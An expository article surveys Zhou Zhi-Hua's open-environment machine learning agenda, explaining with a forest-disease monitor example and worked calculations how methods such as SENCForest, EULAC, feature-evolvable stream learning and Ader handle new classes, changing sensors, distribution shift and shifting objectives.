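# Zhou Zhi-Hua's open-environment machine learning and its bearing on reliable AI

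## What is open-environment machine learning, and where did the agenda come from?

Open-environment machine learning is the study of how a trained model can keep working when conditions change after training. The name and the agenda come from Zhou Zhi-Hua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University. According to the university, he received his doctorate there in 2000, founded the research group LAMDA ("Learning And Mining from DatA") in 2004, and is now a professor and vice president.

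Most of the agenda concerns supervised learning, in which a developer starts with examples that each pair a feature vector x (a list of measurements) with a label y (the right answer). A learning algorithm uses the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) to fit a function f from the space X of possible feature vectors to the set Y of labels. The developer then applies f to new, unlabeled feature vectors. The task is called classification when the labels are categories and regression when they are numbers. Zhou writes mainly about classification.

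For f to be of any use later, something has to stay the same between training and use. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment machine learning*, lists four things that researchers usually hold fixed:

- the set of classes, so that every future case belongs to a class on the original list;
- the features, so that every future case arrives with the same measurements;
- the data distribution, meaning the probabilities that generate the cases;
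- the objective, meaning the measure of success that the model should do well on.

Zhou calls a setting where all four hold a "close environment" (more usually, "closed environment"). In an open environment, any of them may change after training. Difficulty alone does not make an environment open. For example, blurred photographs of familiar tree diseases pose no open-environment problem if the training photographs had the same blur.

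### Four changes in one forest

Zhou's running example is a monitor for forest diseases, in which a model classifies signals from sensors among the trees.

If an insect pest new to the region invades the forest and causes a new disease, the correct label lies outside Y. A conventional classifier can only choose labels from Y, so it labels the new disease as a known one. A longer list of labels would not solve this problem, because some forest diseases are new to everyone.

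The sensors change as well. Some batteries run out, and foresters install new devices, so later feature vectors come from a different space than the training data. Zhou points out that the model can ignore the class for a disease that disappears from the forest, but if a sensor disappears, the model loses an input it relied on and its performance can drop badly.

A team may train the model on summer signals and still need it in winter. The change of season might only affect how often each reading occurs, while its meaning stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. Or the same reading might now point to a different disease, which is concept drift. In a live monitor, either kind of change can happen at any time, and more than once.

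Zhou illustrates the fourth change with the related task of dispatching sensors. At first, the operators send out many sensors to make the monitoring accurate. Once accuracy is fairly high, they dispatch others to keep the system running on as little energy as possible. A model that is optimal on one measure may not be optimal on another, and Zhou hopes to avoid collecting new data to train a replacement. He adds that researchers have rarely studied this problem.

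Zhou treats the four changes separately but concedes that they often occur together in practice. A hard winter could drain some sensors' batteries and shift the readings of the rest in the same week. He also acknowledges that learning under change is not always possible. If the distribution can change arbitrarily at every moment, in unknown ways, past data don't help predict what comes next. The methods therefore rely on assumptions that limit the change, such as that the latest data resemble the data just before them. Their usefulness depends a good deal on how often such assumptions hold.

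### Why not simulate the changes, or just retrain?

Two remedies suggest themselves, and Zhou rejects both.

Zhou argues that training a powerful model, such as a deep neural network, on invented examples of possible changes works only if the developer knows, or can at least estimate, what will change and how. A developer might be able to create examples for summer and winter, since foresters know that winter is coming, but not for a pest or disease that nobody has imagined. Zhou considers a model that covers all possible classes either impossible or unbearably expensive.

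The other remedy is to wait for the change and then train again. Training on the new data alone takes little computation, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses its earlier abilities. A network keeps what it has learned in one shared set of numerical weights. Further training moves the weights to reduce the error on the new examples, and nothing in that process preserves the values that the old answers depended on. A network refined on winter signals alone may get worse at summer ones. Training on all the data, old and new, avoids this, but the developer must store it all and repeat the whole computation at every change. Zhou mentions a middle course, keeping a well-chosen subsample of the old data, but he still expects this to require huge resources.

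The strength of the objection to storing data and retraining repeatedly depends on scale, and Zhou gives no figures. A forest monitor with 200 sensors that each report one number a minute would collect about 105 million readings a year. At eight bytes each, the readings would take up less than a gigabyte, which any laptop can hold. The storage objection looks weak here, although repeated retraining might still be a burden on a small device in the field. The objection is stronger for video, for a large online service, or where changes come so often that each retrained model is out of date by the time training finishes.

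In many applications, data arrive as a stream, so the developer can't wait to have all of them before training a model. Zhou therefore requires the model to work from the start and improve as more data arrive. When new classes can appear, the deployed model should classify familiar cases correctly and flag any that fall outside its known classes. A person then names the new class, and an update adds it to the known classes after only a few more examples. Ideally, Zhou writes, none of this should depend on retraining from a store of all past data. For shifting distributions, he describes a stricter standard under which the algorithm reads each item only once and needs an amount of memory that does not grow with the length of the stream.

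The word "ideally" matters in that passage because some of the methods for new classes that Zhou cites, including work from his own group, need all the data at hand. He notes that they cannot be applied directly to data streams.

### How the agenda differs from its neighbours

Much of this will sound familiar to anyone in machine learning, and Zhou spends much of the article distinguishing the agenda from other fields. Some of these distinctions are clearer than others.

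The distinction from zero-shot learning seems the clearest. Zero-shot learning also requires a model to recognise classes that had no training examples, but the developer supplies side information, such as a description of each class. For example, a forester might read about a foreign beetle and describe its damage to the system before the beetle arrives. In Zhou's terms, that class is known but missing from the data. His own problem concerns classes that nobody can describe to the system in advance.

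Open-set recognition, which asks a system to recognise the known classes and reject everything else, comes closer. It grew out of classifiers with a reject option, which abstain when their confidence is low but still assume that the list of classes is complete. Open-set recognition drops that assumption. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) separates known unknowns, which a model cannot classify with confidence, from unknown unknowns, for which its predictions are generally confident and wrong. Rejection is therefore difficult, because a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs misses these confident errors. Zhou objects that open-set recognition stops at rejection, so a system that has rejected a hundred beetle-damaged trees is no closer to identifying the disease than it was after the first.

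Class-incremental learning, by contrast, adds classes to a trained model, but Zhou observes that earlier studies generally assumed that someone had already identified the new class. His first problem combines identifying new classes with adding them to the model, and in 2022 it was fair to present that combination as a distinct research problem.

Combining them is less distinctive now, because others have done it too. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying text in several languages, covers a task called open-set learning and discovery, in which new classes gradually appear in the test data. The system must detect them and later learn to recognise them without getting worse at the old ones. *MOSLD-Bench* traces this task to a 2022 paper by Zheng and colleagues. It also describes a 2023 variant, open-set class-incremental learning, that restricts access to training data the model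 has already processed. This variant is nearly the same as Zhou's first problem, including most of the storage condition.

Zhou's disagreement with continual learning is about resources. He shares the field's aim of helping neural networks learn new things without forgetting old ones, but objects that its methods generally need offline training and many passes over large batches of data. This objection applies only to the methods of the time. A continual-learning method that processed each item once and kept little in memory would avoid it.

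Domain adaptation, which carries a model from one data distribution to another, differs from open-environment learning mainly in being narrower. Zhou places it under his third change and adds that in a data stream the distribution can shift at any stage, not only between training and testing. He treats research on out-of-distribution data the same way, since handling one different distribution is simpler than handling one that keeps changing. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can also struggle in a changing world, because a change can invalidate what the system learned by exploring. Zhou notes that existing methods for adapting such systems assume that changes are neither frequent nor continuous.

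Zhou's opening pages also address the similarly named "open-world" machine learning, a term other researchers had used for unseen classes or out-of-distribution data. He answered that an unseen class known in advance stays within the closed environment, while an unknown one belongs under his first heading. The works he cited included a survey by Jitendra Parmar and colleagues. Usage has since shifted, and "open-world" and "open-environment" now name almost the same problem where new classes are concerned. In *OpenCML*, Parmar and Thakur (2025) present a system that discovers unknown classes, creates categories for them and learns these one by one. They report a highest average accuracy of 82.54% over four rounds and a minimum of 65.87%. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes the field as a cycle of rejecting unknown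 inputs, grouping them into new classes and learning those classes without forgetting.

Zhou's scheme is still broader than the open-world cycle, which has no separate place for sensors that come and go or for operators who change their minds about the goal. This makes its four items a more useful checklist of what can go wrong after deployment. It is less clear whether the four belong together as a single research problem, since they mostly lack a shared method, although Zhou does cite a 2020 paper on features and distributions that change together. Li and Cherukuri (2023), in *Embrace open-environment machine learning for robust AI*, credit Zhou with a detailed explanation of how the agenda differs from related efforts, but they do not test that explanation against any of these fields.

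### Where the agenda came from

The group began this work before it was called open-environment machine learning. Gan Xiao (甘晓, 2026) dates the start to about 2012 in *为人工智能打造应对现实世界复杂变化的理论方法体系*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Zhou told Gan that the team thought basic research should move on to something unsolved, because researchers had already spent 30 years training models with large data sets in closed environments. In the team's view, the principles were basically mature and the remaining work was large-scale engineering. Zhou was recalling this about fourteen years later, so his account may make the decision seem more orderly than it was.

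The publications fit the story reasonably well. Part of the agenda goes back further, to a 2002 paper by Zhou and Chen that distinguished incremental learning of examples, attributes and classes, anticipating two of the four changes. In 2014 Da, Yu and Zhou published a method for classes missing from the labelled data. In *Learnware*, a 2016 essay on sharing trained models, Zhou complained that a model may perform badly or become useless once its environment changes. By the end of 2018 the group had papers on all four changes. The 2022 article named and organised existing work, and Zhou describes the article as mostly a brief summary of what he and his colleagues had done.

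Gan also calls the team one of the earliest in the world to work on the subject. That may well be true of the four-part programme, but its parts have longer histories. Zhou's own reference list includes a 1994 paper by Helmbold and Long on tracking drifting concepts and a 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues on open-set recognition. Gan's article appeared on the newspaper's page for the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which paid for much of the research.

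That support included a grant for innovative research groups, for a project whose title translates as "Machine learning for open and dynamic environments". The foundation created a separate discipline code for artificial intelligence in 2018. Zhou's team applied in 2019, and the project began in 2020 as the first group grant under the new code. Zhou acknowledges funding from the same foundation in the 2022 article.

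The scheme has since spread within Nanjing University. In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, Guo, Jia and Shao (2024) apply it to learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, where the unlabelled examples may differ from the labelled ones in their classes, features or distribution. This stretches the original idea somewhat, from change after training to mismatch within the training data, which need not involve any change over time.

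Gan writes that the group project's team reduced the difficulties of the real world to four: few samples, changing distributions, frequent updates and interaction. This list is different from the 2022 list, which also has four items. New situations come with little historical data, so a model must generalise from a handful of cases. The underlying patterns also change, so it must keep learning. Data collected beforehand are not enough, so it must obtain key information by exploring actively and by interacting with people and its surroundings.

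Only the changing distribution appears on both lists. The 2022 list sorts what can change, while the list in Gan's article comes closer to describing why any such change is hard to handle. Its items on few samples and frequent updates restate the demands of the data stream. Interaction has a smaller role in the 2022 article, where it mainly means a person naming a new class. Gan's list does not include lost sensors or altered goals.

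## How can a model recognise and learn a class it was never taught?

Suppose the pest from Zhou's forest example arrives, and the sensors pick up a disease that the monitor has no label for. Mu, Ting and Zhou (2016), in *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes*, split the problem into three tasks: detecting items of the new class, classifying items of the known classes, and updating the model to include the new class. They regard detection as the critical task. A missed item gets a wrong label, and a false alarm can end up in the examples the model later learns from.

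### What makes detection possible

A detector learns only from known classes, and every known class has outliers. For instance, a tree with a common disease may give odd readings because it is very old. If a new disease produces the same readings, the detector has no way to tell the two diseases apart. Zhou concedes that detection is therefore not always possible. His approach assumes that items of a new class are more abnormal than the outliers of known classes. Where this assumption fails for the original features, he suggests searching for other features for which it holds.

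Zhou thinks the assumption is reasonable in many real tasks, though he doesn't say how often it holds. He mentions a case where it may not hold, in which a tree has a known disease and a new one at once and its readings fall among those of the known disease.

Theorists study much the same question under the name out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling whether an item comes from the training distribution. Detection is "learnable" if enough training examples bring the detector's error as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) proved several impossibility theorems, but also found practical cases in which the theorems' conditions may not hold.

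Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is not guaranteed to be learnable even when known and new items never coincide. A finite training sample fits infinitely many distributions, so an empty spot in the data may belong to a new class or to a part of a known class that the sample missed.

A detector can recognise new classes if there is a gap between them and the known ones. If new items always lie more than some distance τ from the known classes, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training item and flag the rest without missing any new ones. False alarms become rarer as the training items cover more of the known classes. If the known data also lie within a bounded region, one can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri show that sufficiently smooth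 probability densities can replace the gap.

Zhou's assumption resembles a looser form of the gap condition. Nobody can check either one before seeing the new class. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have properties of this kind.

### How SENCForest works

Mu and colleagues based a method called SENCForest on Zhou's assumption. It builds on isolation forest, an outlier-detection method that Zhou published with Fei Tony Liu and Kai Ming Ting in 2008.

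To grow an isolation tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the training data, picks a feature at random, and cuts the data at a random value between the feature's minimum and maximum. It keeps cutting each part in the same way until the parts are very small. An item's path length is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the item's final region, or leaf. Outliers tend to have short paths because a random cut easily lands in the empty space around them.

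Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length for data with one feature. It is the sum, over all gaps between neighbouring training values, of the gap's width divided by the distance from the item to the gap's far end. With training values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the item at 10 has an expected path length of 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 6/6, or about 1.4. The item at 3 has 1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1 + 6/7, or about 3.4.

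Path length alone can't identify a new class, however. Every cut falls within the range of the training data, so a later reading of 50 would land in the same leaf as the 10 and have the same path length. SENCForest therefore adds a boundary:

1. In each tree, the algorithm sorts the leaves by path length and splits the list into short and long paths, at the point where the two parts have the most similar standard deviations.
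2. In each short-path leaf, it draws a ball around the training items, with its centre at their mean and its edge at the farthest one. If a leaf held training readings of 10, 11 and 15, the centre would be 12 and the radius 3.
3. A later item inside the ball counts as an outlier of a known class. An item in the same leaf but outside the ball counts as new, as the reading of 50 would.

The same trees also classify items. The algorithm records how many training items of each class fell in each leaf, and the tree assigns later items that fall in a leaf to the most common class there. The forest outputs the result that most of its trees output, which is either a known class or "new". The algorithm discards the training set after training.

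Items that the forest flags as new go into a buffer. Once the buffer is full, the algorithm gives everything in it one new label and passes a random sample down each tree. Where a leaf becomes too crowded, the algorithm regrows it into a small subtree. This requires examples of the known classes, which are no longer available, so the algorithm creates stand-ins. For a leaf that once held three items of a known class, it places three identical stand-ins at the recorded centre. No cut can separate identical items, so they stay together in one leaf of the new subtree.

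Mu and colleagues conclude that an update leaves the predictions for known classes unchanged. This is true for an item at the centre of an old leaf, but a real item elsewhere in the leaf could fall on the wrong side of a new cut. Some forgetting therefore seems possible, although only in leaves that the new class has reached. The method avoids storing old data, and it limits memory use by starting a new forest after every few classes and deleting forests that no longer recognise anything in the stream.

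Zheng and colleagues find that isolation forest is less sensitive to anomalies that lie between normal points, a weakness SENCForest might inherit. Suppose the training readings are 1, 2, 3, 13, 14 and 15. A later reading of 8 belongs to neither group, but by their formulas its expected path length is about 2.7, compared with 2.5 for the known readings 1 and 15. By this measure, 8 looks more normal than 1 or 15. SENCForest looks for new classes only in short-path leaves, so it could miss a new disease whose readings fall between those of two known ones. It is unclear how often this happens when the data have many features.

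### How well does it detect new classes?

Mu and colleagues tested SENCForest on five data sets: synthetic points, network intrusions, forest cover types, movements recorded by smartphone, and MNIST handwritten digits. They simulated new classes by withholding some classes from training. On the four real data sets, they trained the model on 500 items from each of two classes. A stream of 2,500 items followed, with one new class present from the start and another arriving after 1,000 items. The buffer held 250 items, and they ran ten trials per data set.

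They scored detection by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged items that are new with the share of new items that the detector flags. SENCForest had the highest average score on all five data sets, but two of its leads were not statistically significant: the one over LACU-SVM, the 2014 method by Da, Yu and Zhou, on MNIST, and the one over ECSMiner, a clustering method, on forest cover.

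SENCForest was compared with eight other methods, but fewer than eight competed with it at detecting new classes, since one used SENCForest's own detector with a different classifier and another had no detector. However, the rivals that updated their models had the advantage of true labels, which SENCForest did not receive. In a longer MNIST stream where new classes arrived twelve times, SENCForest's accuracy held up while that of LACU-SVM and ECSMiner declined.

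The test's main weakness is that the new classes were common. Each made up a third of the stream in the first period and a quarter in the second, whereas a new forest disease would probably start out rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings come from the new disease, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900. It then has 100 correct detections and 198 false alarms. About two-thirds of the readings in the buffer would come from known diseases, and the update would teach the model to classify all of those readings as new.

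*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) compares ten methods on nine data sets, in a test designed around rare classes and concept drift, which Mu and colleagues had left for future work. The paper's own method, SCIL, uses a neural network that compresses each item and then reconstructs it. SCIL treats an item as new if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold for the class that the network predicts. Before learning a new class, it discards the buffered items farthest from the centre, which should remove some of the false alarms. It needs a small store of recent data, with up to 1,000 items of the most common class and 30 of each other class.

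Li and colleagues ran an adapted isolation forest but not SENCForest itself. They adopted SENCForest's accuracy measure, the share of all items that a method handles correctly. On forest cover data, the adapted forest scored 0.444 and SCIL scored 0.998. The adapted forest uses a simple distance threshold in place of SENCForest's balls, so these scores are weak evidence of how SENCForest would have done.

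Accuracy can hide failure on rare classes. On forest cover, a version of SCIL without incremental learning reached an accuracy of 0.994, but the geometric mean of its recognition rates for each class was only 0.658. The geometric mean falls to zero if a method misses even one class completely. Several older methods scored zero after the first drift on some data sets, because they mistook drifted items of the common class for rare ones. But on MNIST, the adapted isolation forest had a higher geometric mean than SCIL, at 0.954 against 0.920.

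### Finding the new class by subtraction

A developer who can wait and collect unlabelled data from the new environment has another option. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, developed it under the name EULAC. ("Augmented class" is their term for a new class, and EULAC lumps all new classes together.) It rests on what they call the class shift condition:

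P_te = θP_kc + (1 − θ)P_ac

Here P_te is the distribution of the data on which the model will be tested, P_kc that of the known classes and P_ac that of the new class, while θ is the known classes' share of the test data. The labelled data provide information about P_kc, and the unlabelled data about P_te. Subtracting one from the other leaves the new class:

(1 − θ)p_ac(x) = p_te(x) − θp_kc(x)

Suppose θ is 0.6, and at some reading x the test data have a density of 0.5 and the known classes a density of 0.3. The known classes account for 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of the 0.5, which leaves 0.32 for the new class. An item with this reading therefore has a probability of 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 of being new. This method can work even when the new class lies close to the known ones.

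EULAC applies the subtraction to a classifier's average loss (its penalty for errors), so it never has to estimate the densities. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, later put the idea in a simpler form that works for any loss function L:

R(f) = θ·E_kc[L(f(x), y) − L(f(x), new)] + E_te[L(f(x), new)]

E_kc is an average over the known classes, and E_te is an average over the test data. The last term calculates the loss as though every unlabelled item belonged to the new class. Some of these items belong to known classes, so the first term uses the labelled data to subtract their new-class loss and add the loss for the correct label y. If the class shift condition holds and θ is correct, this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the test data, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples.

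Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse the learned classifier can be than the best one of its type. The bound is proportional to (K + 1)/√n_l + (K + 1)/√n_u, where K is the number of known classes, n_l the number of labelled items and n_u the number of unlabelled items. Quadrupling both kinds of data halves the bound. Adding only unlabelled data has a limited effect, because the first term doesn't change. The bound assumes that θ is known, and it doesn't guarantee that the best classifier of the chosen type is accurate.

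The developer has to estimate θ. The method Zhang and colleagues use finds the largest share of the unlabelled data that the known classes could account for. Its guarantee depends on a separability condition, so EULAC also needs an assumption about how the new class differs from the known ones. The known classes must also keep the same appearance. An extended version allows them to become more or less common, but they still cannot change in appearance, for example in winter.

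The main experiment covered nine data sets, with half the classes withheld and with 500 labelled, 1,000 unlabelled and 1,000 test items. EULAC had the best average macro-F1 (the F-measure averaged over classes) on eight of them. On MNIST it scored 80.66, against 75.38 for the next best method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a version with a deep neural network had an AUC of 85.2, against 69.9 for the best rival. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that the method ranks a random item from a new class as more likely to be new than a random item from a known class. On two easier image sets, EULAC was roughly level with the best rival.

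EULAC had an advantage in these comparisons because its unlabelled data contained the new classes. Only two of the six rivals in the main experiment also used unlabelled data, but those two often did worse than methods without it, a result Zhang and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen settings. The rivals' CIFAR-10 scores came from an earlier paper.

A wrong θ clearly harms EULAC, and setting it too low does more damage than setting it too high. In the worked example, guessing a θ of 0.3 instead of 0.6 would raise the estimated probability of a new class from 0.64 to 0.82. Across a whole data set, such an error would make the classifier label many items from known classes as new.

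Shu and colleagues compared their generalised method with EULAC on ten data sets. Theirs had higher accuracy and macro-F1 on all ten, and a higher AUC on nine. They also added a penalty that applies when the estimated loss on the new class drops below zero, a symptom of overfitting, since the true loss cannot be negative. EULAC looked less dominant in their tests than in the original paper. On three of the six smaller data sets, its macro-F1 was below that of a simple combination of isolation forest and a standard classifier. Shu's team used linear models on those smaller data sets, whereas Zhang's had used more flexible ones, which may explain part of the difference. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) extends the approach to training items that come with several candidate labels.

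### Classes hidden in the training data

A new class may also be present in the labelled data under the wrong name. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, give the example of community clinics that cannot afford CT scanners. These clinics record patients with lung cancer as having asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on these records has no lung cancer class, and more records of the same kind won't reveal one, because they lack the feature that would distinguish the disease.

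Exploratory machine learning tries to find that feature. It starts with a model that can decline to answer when its confidence is low. If the model declines too often, the developer has reason to suspect a hidden class, although low confidence may also mean that the features are too poor to separate the known classes. The developer then measures several candidate features on a limited number of training items. After each round, the algorithm drops the least helpful half of the candidates, so that more of the budget goes to the promising ones. It then trains a second model with the best feature. The first model classifies the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the second. People examine the cases that remain uncertain.

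Zhang, Zhao and Zhou prove that if a developer divides a budget of B measurements equally among K candidate features, the excess error shrinks in proportion to √(K/B). If the developer knew the best feature from the start, the error would shrink in proportion to 1/√B. By this guarantee, a search among nine candidates needs about nine times as many measurements to reach the same error as knowing the best feature in advance, although dropping poor candidates early can reduce that number.

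The benefit depends on how weak the original features are. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers hid several digits under other labels and allowed 30% of the possible extra measurements. With the weakest original features, accuracy rose from 57.47% under ordinary supervised learning to 86.98% under the new method. With the strongest, it fell from 93.39% to 92.50%. The method also did best in a test with body sensors, where jogging was hidden among examples of walking and running.

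The method relies on confident predictions being correct. In the body-sensor test, the researchers assigned the wrong labels at random, so similar movements carried conflicting labels, which could lower the first model's confidence. Real mistakes may be more consistent. If every clinic recorded lung cancer as pneumonia, a model could learn to repeat the error with confidence, and the method might never search for a new feature. In 2022, Zhou described the research on such hidden classes as a single "very preliminary" study.

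## How can a model adapt when its features, data distribution or objective change?

Even if no new disease ever arrives, any of the other three changes on Zhou's list can make the forest monitor fail.

### When the features change

A model built for 50 sensors can't run once 20 of them have failed. The developer could train a new model on the sensors that now work, but it would have very little data at first and would use nothing the old model learned. Zhou describes two ways to carry some of that learning over.

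The first works when some of the old sensors outlast the rest. While all of them still work, the developer trains one model on every feature and another on only the features that will survive. For linear models, Zhou gives this training objective:

minimise Σ(w·x − y)² + Σ(v·s − y)² + αΣ(w·x − v·s)² + γ(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²)

Here x is the full list of features, s is the part that survives, and w and v are the weights of the two models. The first two terms fit each model to the labels, the third keeps their predictions close, and the last discourages large weights. When the other sensors fail, the smaller model, which needs only s, keeps running. The developer combines it with a third model trained on both the surviving sensors and the new ones.

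Zhou likens this to compressing what the full model has learned into the smaller one. But in the linear form above, the third term can only help through the penalty on large weights. If γ is zero, the smaller model makes the same predictions on the training data whatever the value of α, because the labels already contain everything the surviving features could copy from the full model. Most of the benefit probably comes from having a model ready that doesn't need the failed sensors. The developer also has to know in advance which sensors will last.

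The second way works even if none of the old features survive. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) assumes that the new sensors start working shortly before the old ones stop. During this overlap, the algorithm uses least squares to learn a linear map from new readings to old ones. Once the old sensors stop, it uses the map to reconstruct their readings and feeds these to the old model.

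Suppose an old sensor and its replacement run side by side for three readings. The new one reads 1, 2 and 3 while the old one reads 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0. The least-squares multiplier for converting new readings to old ones is (1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9 + 3 × 6.0)/(1² + 2² + 3²) = 27.9/14, or about 2. After the old sensor fails, the new one reads 4, which converts to an old reading of about 8. From that, the old model predicts, say, a disease score of 0.8. A second model, trained from scratch on the new sensor's readings, predicts 0.2.

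The algorithm starts by giving both models a weight of 0.5, so it predicts 0.5. Once the true answer is known, it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the two to add up to 1. If the tree is diseased (a true score of 1), the squared loss is 0.04 for the old model and 0.64 for the new one. With the η recommended for 100 rounds, about 0.235, this update raises the old model's weight to 0.54. Ten rounds with the same losses would raise it to 0.80. Both models keep learning, so weight can shift back to the new model as it improves.

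Hou and colleagues proved that if each loss lies between 0 and 1, the total loss over T rounds is at most

min(L_old, L_new) + √((T/2) ln 2)

where L_old and L_new are the total losses of the two models. The extra term is about 5.9 for 100 rounds and 59 for 10,000, so the average cost per round falls from 0.059 to 0.006. The guarantee is only relative. If the map is poor and the new model has hardly any data, the combination may be poor too.

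A variant picks one model at random in each round, favouring the one with the larger weight. Its guarantee is relative to a harder target, which uses the old model until the best time to switch, then the new one. Hou and colleagues call this bound the tighter of the two, but its extra term is also larger, at about 18.7 for 100 rounds. The bound is therefore tighter only when a well-timed switch reduces the loss by more than the difference between the extra terms.

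They tested both variants on 30 data sets. For nine of these, they created the new features artificially by applying random linear maps to the old ones, and allowed an overlap of only 5 or 10 items. Combining the models beat starting from scratch on all nine, by 0.2 to 9.9 percentage points of accuracy. On the australian data set, for example, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.9%. However, these artificial features suit a method that assumes a linear map.

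Another 20 data sets came from Reuters documents in two languages, with one language as the old features and the other as the new. Neither variant beat starting from scratch by more than half a percentage point over the whole period. The old model did help in the first few rounds, when help would matter most for a monitor with new sensors. Hou and colleagues explain that the new model had enough data to become good, while errors in the reconstructed features accumulated. The map must also have been weak, because the overlap had only 50 items and the new language had more than 11,000 features, so countless maps fit the overlap perfectly.

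For the last data set, which was real, the team tracked moving goods by radio tags and placed new antennas beside the old ones before the old ones expired. A follow-up, *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2019), reuses this data set but drops the assumption that all old sensors fail at once. If they fail one by one, some old readings are missing from the period when old and new sensors overlap. The algorithm assumes that a few underlying patterns account for all the old readings. It learns these patterns from earlier, complete data and uses the sensors that still work to infer the missing values.

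On the radio-tag data with simulated gaps, a model trained from scratch had a squared error of 2.175, and the combined method had an error of 1.724 with the gaps left in. Filling the gaps reduced the combined method's error to 1.581, and a complete overlap would have given 1.304. On the eight artificial data sets, filling the gaps raised the combined method's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Hou and colleagues attribute such failures to data without a small set of patterns. Their guarantee of exact recovery requires at least 163 working sensors for three patterns, 40 rows to fill and 95% confidence for each row, but the radio-tag data had only 78 old features.

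All of these methods need the true label after every prediction, which is hard to get in a forest, where someone has to go and inspect the tree. *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Yan and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this requirement. Its method also learns from unlabelled items, by encouraging similar items to get similar predictions. It compares each item with a small random sample of earlier ones, and a device with more memory can keep a larger sample.

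### When the distribution shifts

Covariate shift changes P(x), the probability of each set of readings, but not P(y|x), the probability of each label given the readings. Concept drift changes P(y|x). Prior shift changes P(y), the probability of each label, but not P(x|y), the probability of the readings given the label, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

Prior shift is easy to underestimate. Suppose a certain reading occurs in 80% of diseased trees and 20% of healthy ones. If 10% of trees are diseased, a tree with this reading has a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, of being diseased. If the share rises to 30%, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The right prediction has changed even though the disease looks exactly as it did. (The extended version of EULAC handles this kind of shift among known classes.)

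In a data stream, the developer rarely knows which kind of shift is happening. Most methods therefore assume that recent data resemble current data, and Zhou groups them into three families. A sliding window keeps only the latest items. Forgetting gives each item a weight that shrinks with age. If the weight falls by 1% per step, an item 100 steps old counts for about 37% as much as a new one. An ensemble keeps several models, adds and removes members, and shifts weight towards those that are currently doing well.

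Forgetting is practical because a running average lets a method use each data item and then discard it. Zhou cites a method from his group that works this way and needs no prior knowledge of the change. He notes that most window and ensemble methods scan the data several times. Forgetting is a disadvantage when changes recur, because a monitor that no longer retains last winter's patterns must relearn them, whereas an ensemble could have kept the old winter model.

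Deciding how quickly to discard old data is harder. Suppose a quantity drifts by 0.01 per step, and each measurement of it has noise with a standard deviation of 1. An average over the last 100 measurements lags by about 0.5 and has a noise of 0.1. An average over the last 25 lags by only 0.13 and has a noise of 0.2, which is better overall. If the drift were slow enough, the longer window would be better. The right length depends on the speed of the drift, which nobody knows in advance.

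### Tracking a moving target

Work on online learning makes this problem precise. In each round t, a learner chooses a decision x_t, such as the weights of a linear model, then sees a loss function f_t and pays f_t(x_t). The usual measure of success, regret, compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single decision. That is a weak standard if no single decision is good in both summer and winter. Dynamic regret compares the learner with any sequence of decisions u_1, …, u_T:

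Σf_t(x_t) − Σf_t(u_t)

The sequence's path length, P_T = Σ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖, is the total distance it moves. If the best threshold is 0 in summer and 1 in winter, each change of season adds 1 to the path length, whether the threshold moves overnight or over a month.

A standard learner for this setting is online gradient descent, which after each round moves its decision a step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, start from a bound on its dynamic regret with step size η:

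7D²/(4η) + D·P_T/η + ηTG²/2

D is the greatest distance between two allowed decisions, and G is the steepest slope of any loss. The middle term is large when the steps are too small for the learner to keep up, and the last term is large when the steps are so big that it overreacts to each round. If the developer ignores the path length P_T and sets η in proportion to 1/√T, the bound grows as √T · (1 + P_T). A developer who knew P_T could choose a better step size and get √(T(1 + P_T)).

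Zhang, Lu and Zhou's method, Ader, achieves the better rate without knowing P_T:

1. It runs several copies of online gradient descent, called experts, each with a step size twice that of the one before. For T = 10,000 it needs eight.
2. Its own decision is the weighted average of the experts' decisions.
3. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−α × loss), where α is a fixed setting, and rescales the weights.

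Whatever the path length, one expert has a step size within a factor of two of the ideal. The weighting keeps Ader's total loss only slightly above that expert's. It follows the same rule used above to combine old and new models, with experts in place of models.

With T = 10,000 and P_T = 99, and ignoring constants, the old bound is 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the new one is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. If D and G are both 1, no learner can have a regret above 10,000, so the old bound is uninformative. With its constants included, Ader's bound is about 2,300, or 0.23 per round, which is a real guarantee but not a very strong one.

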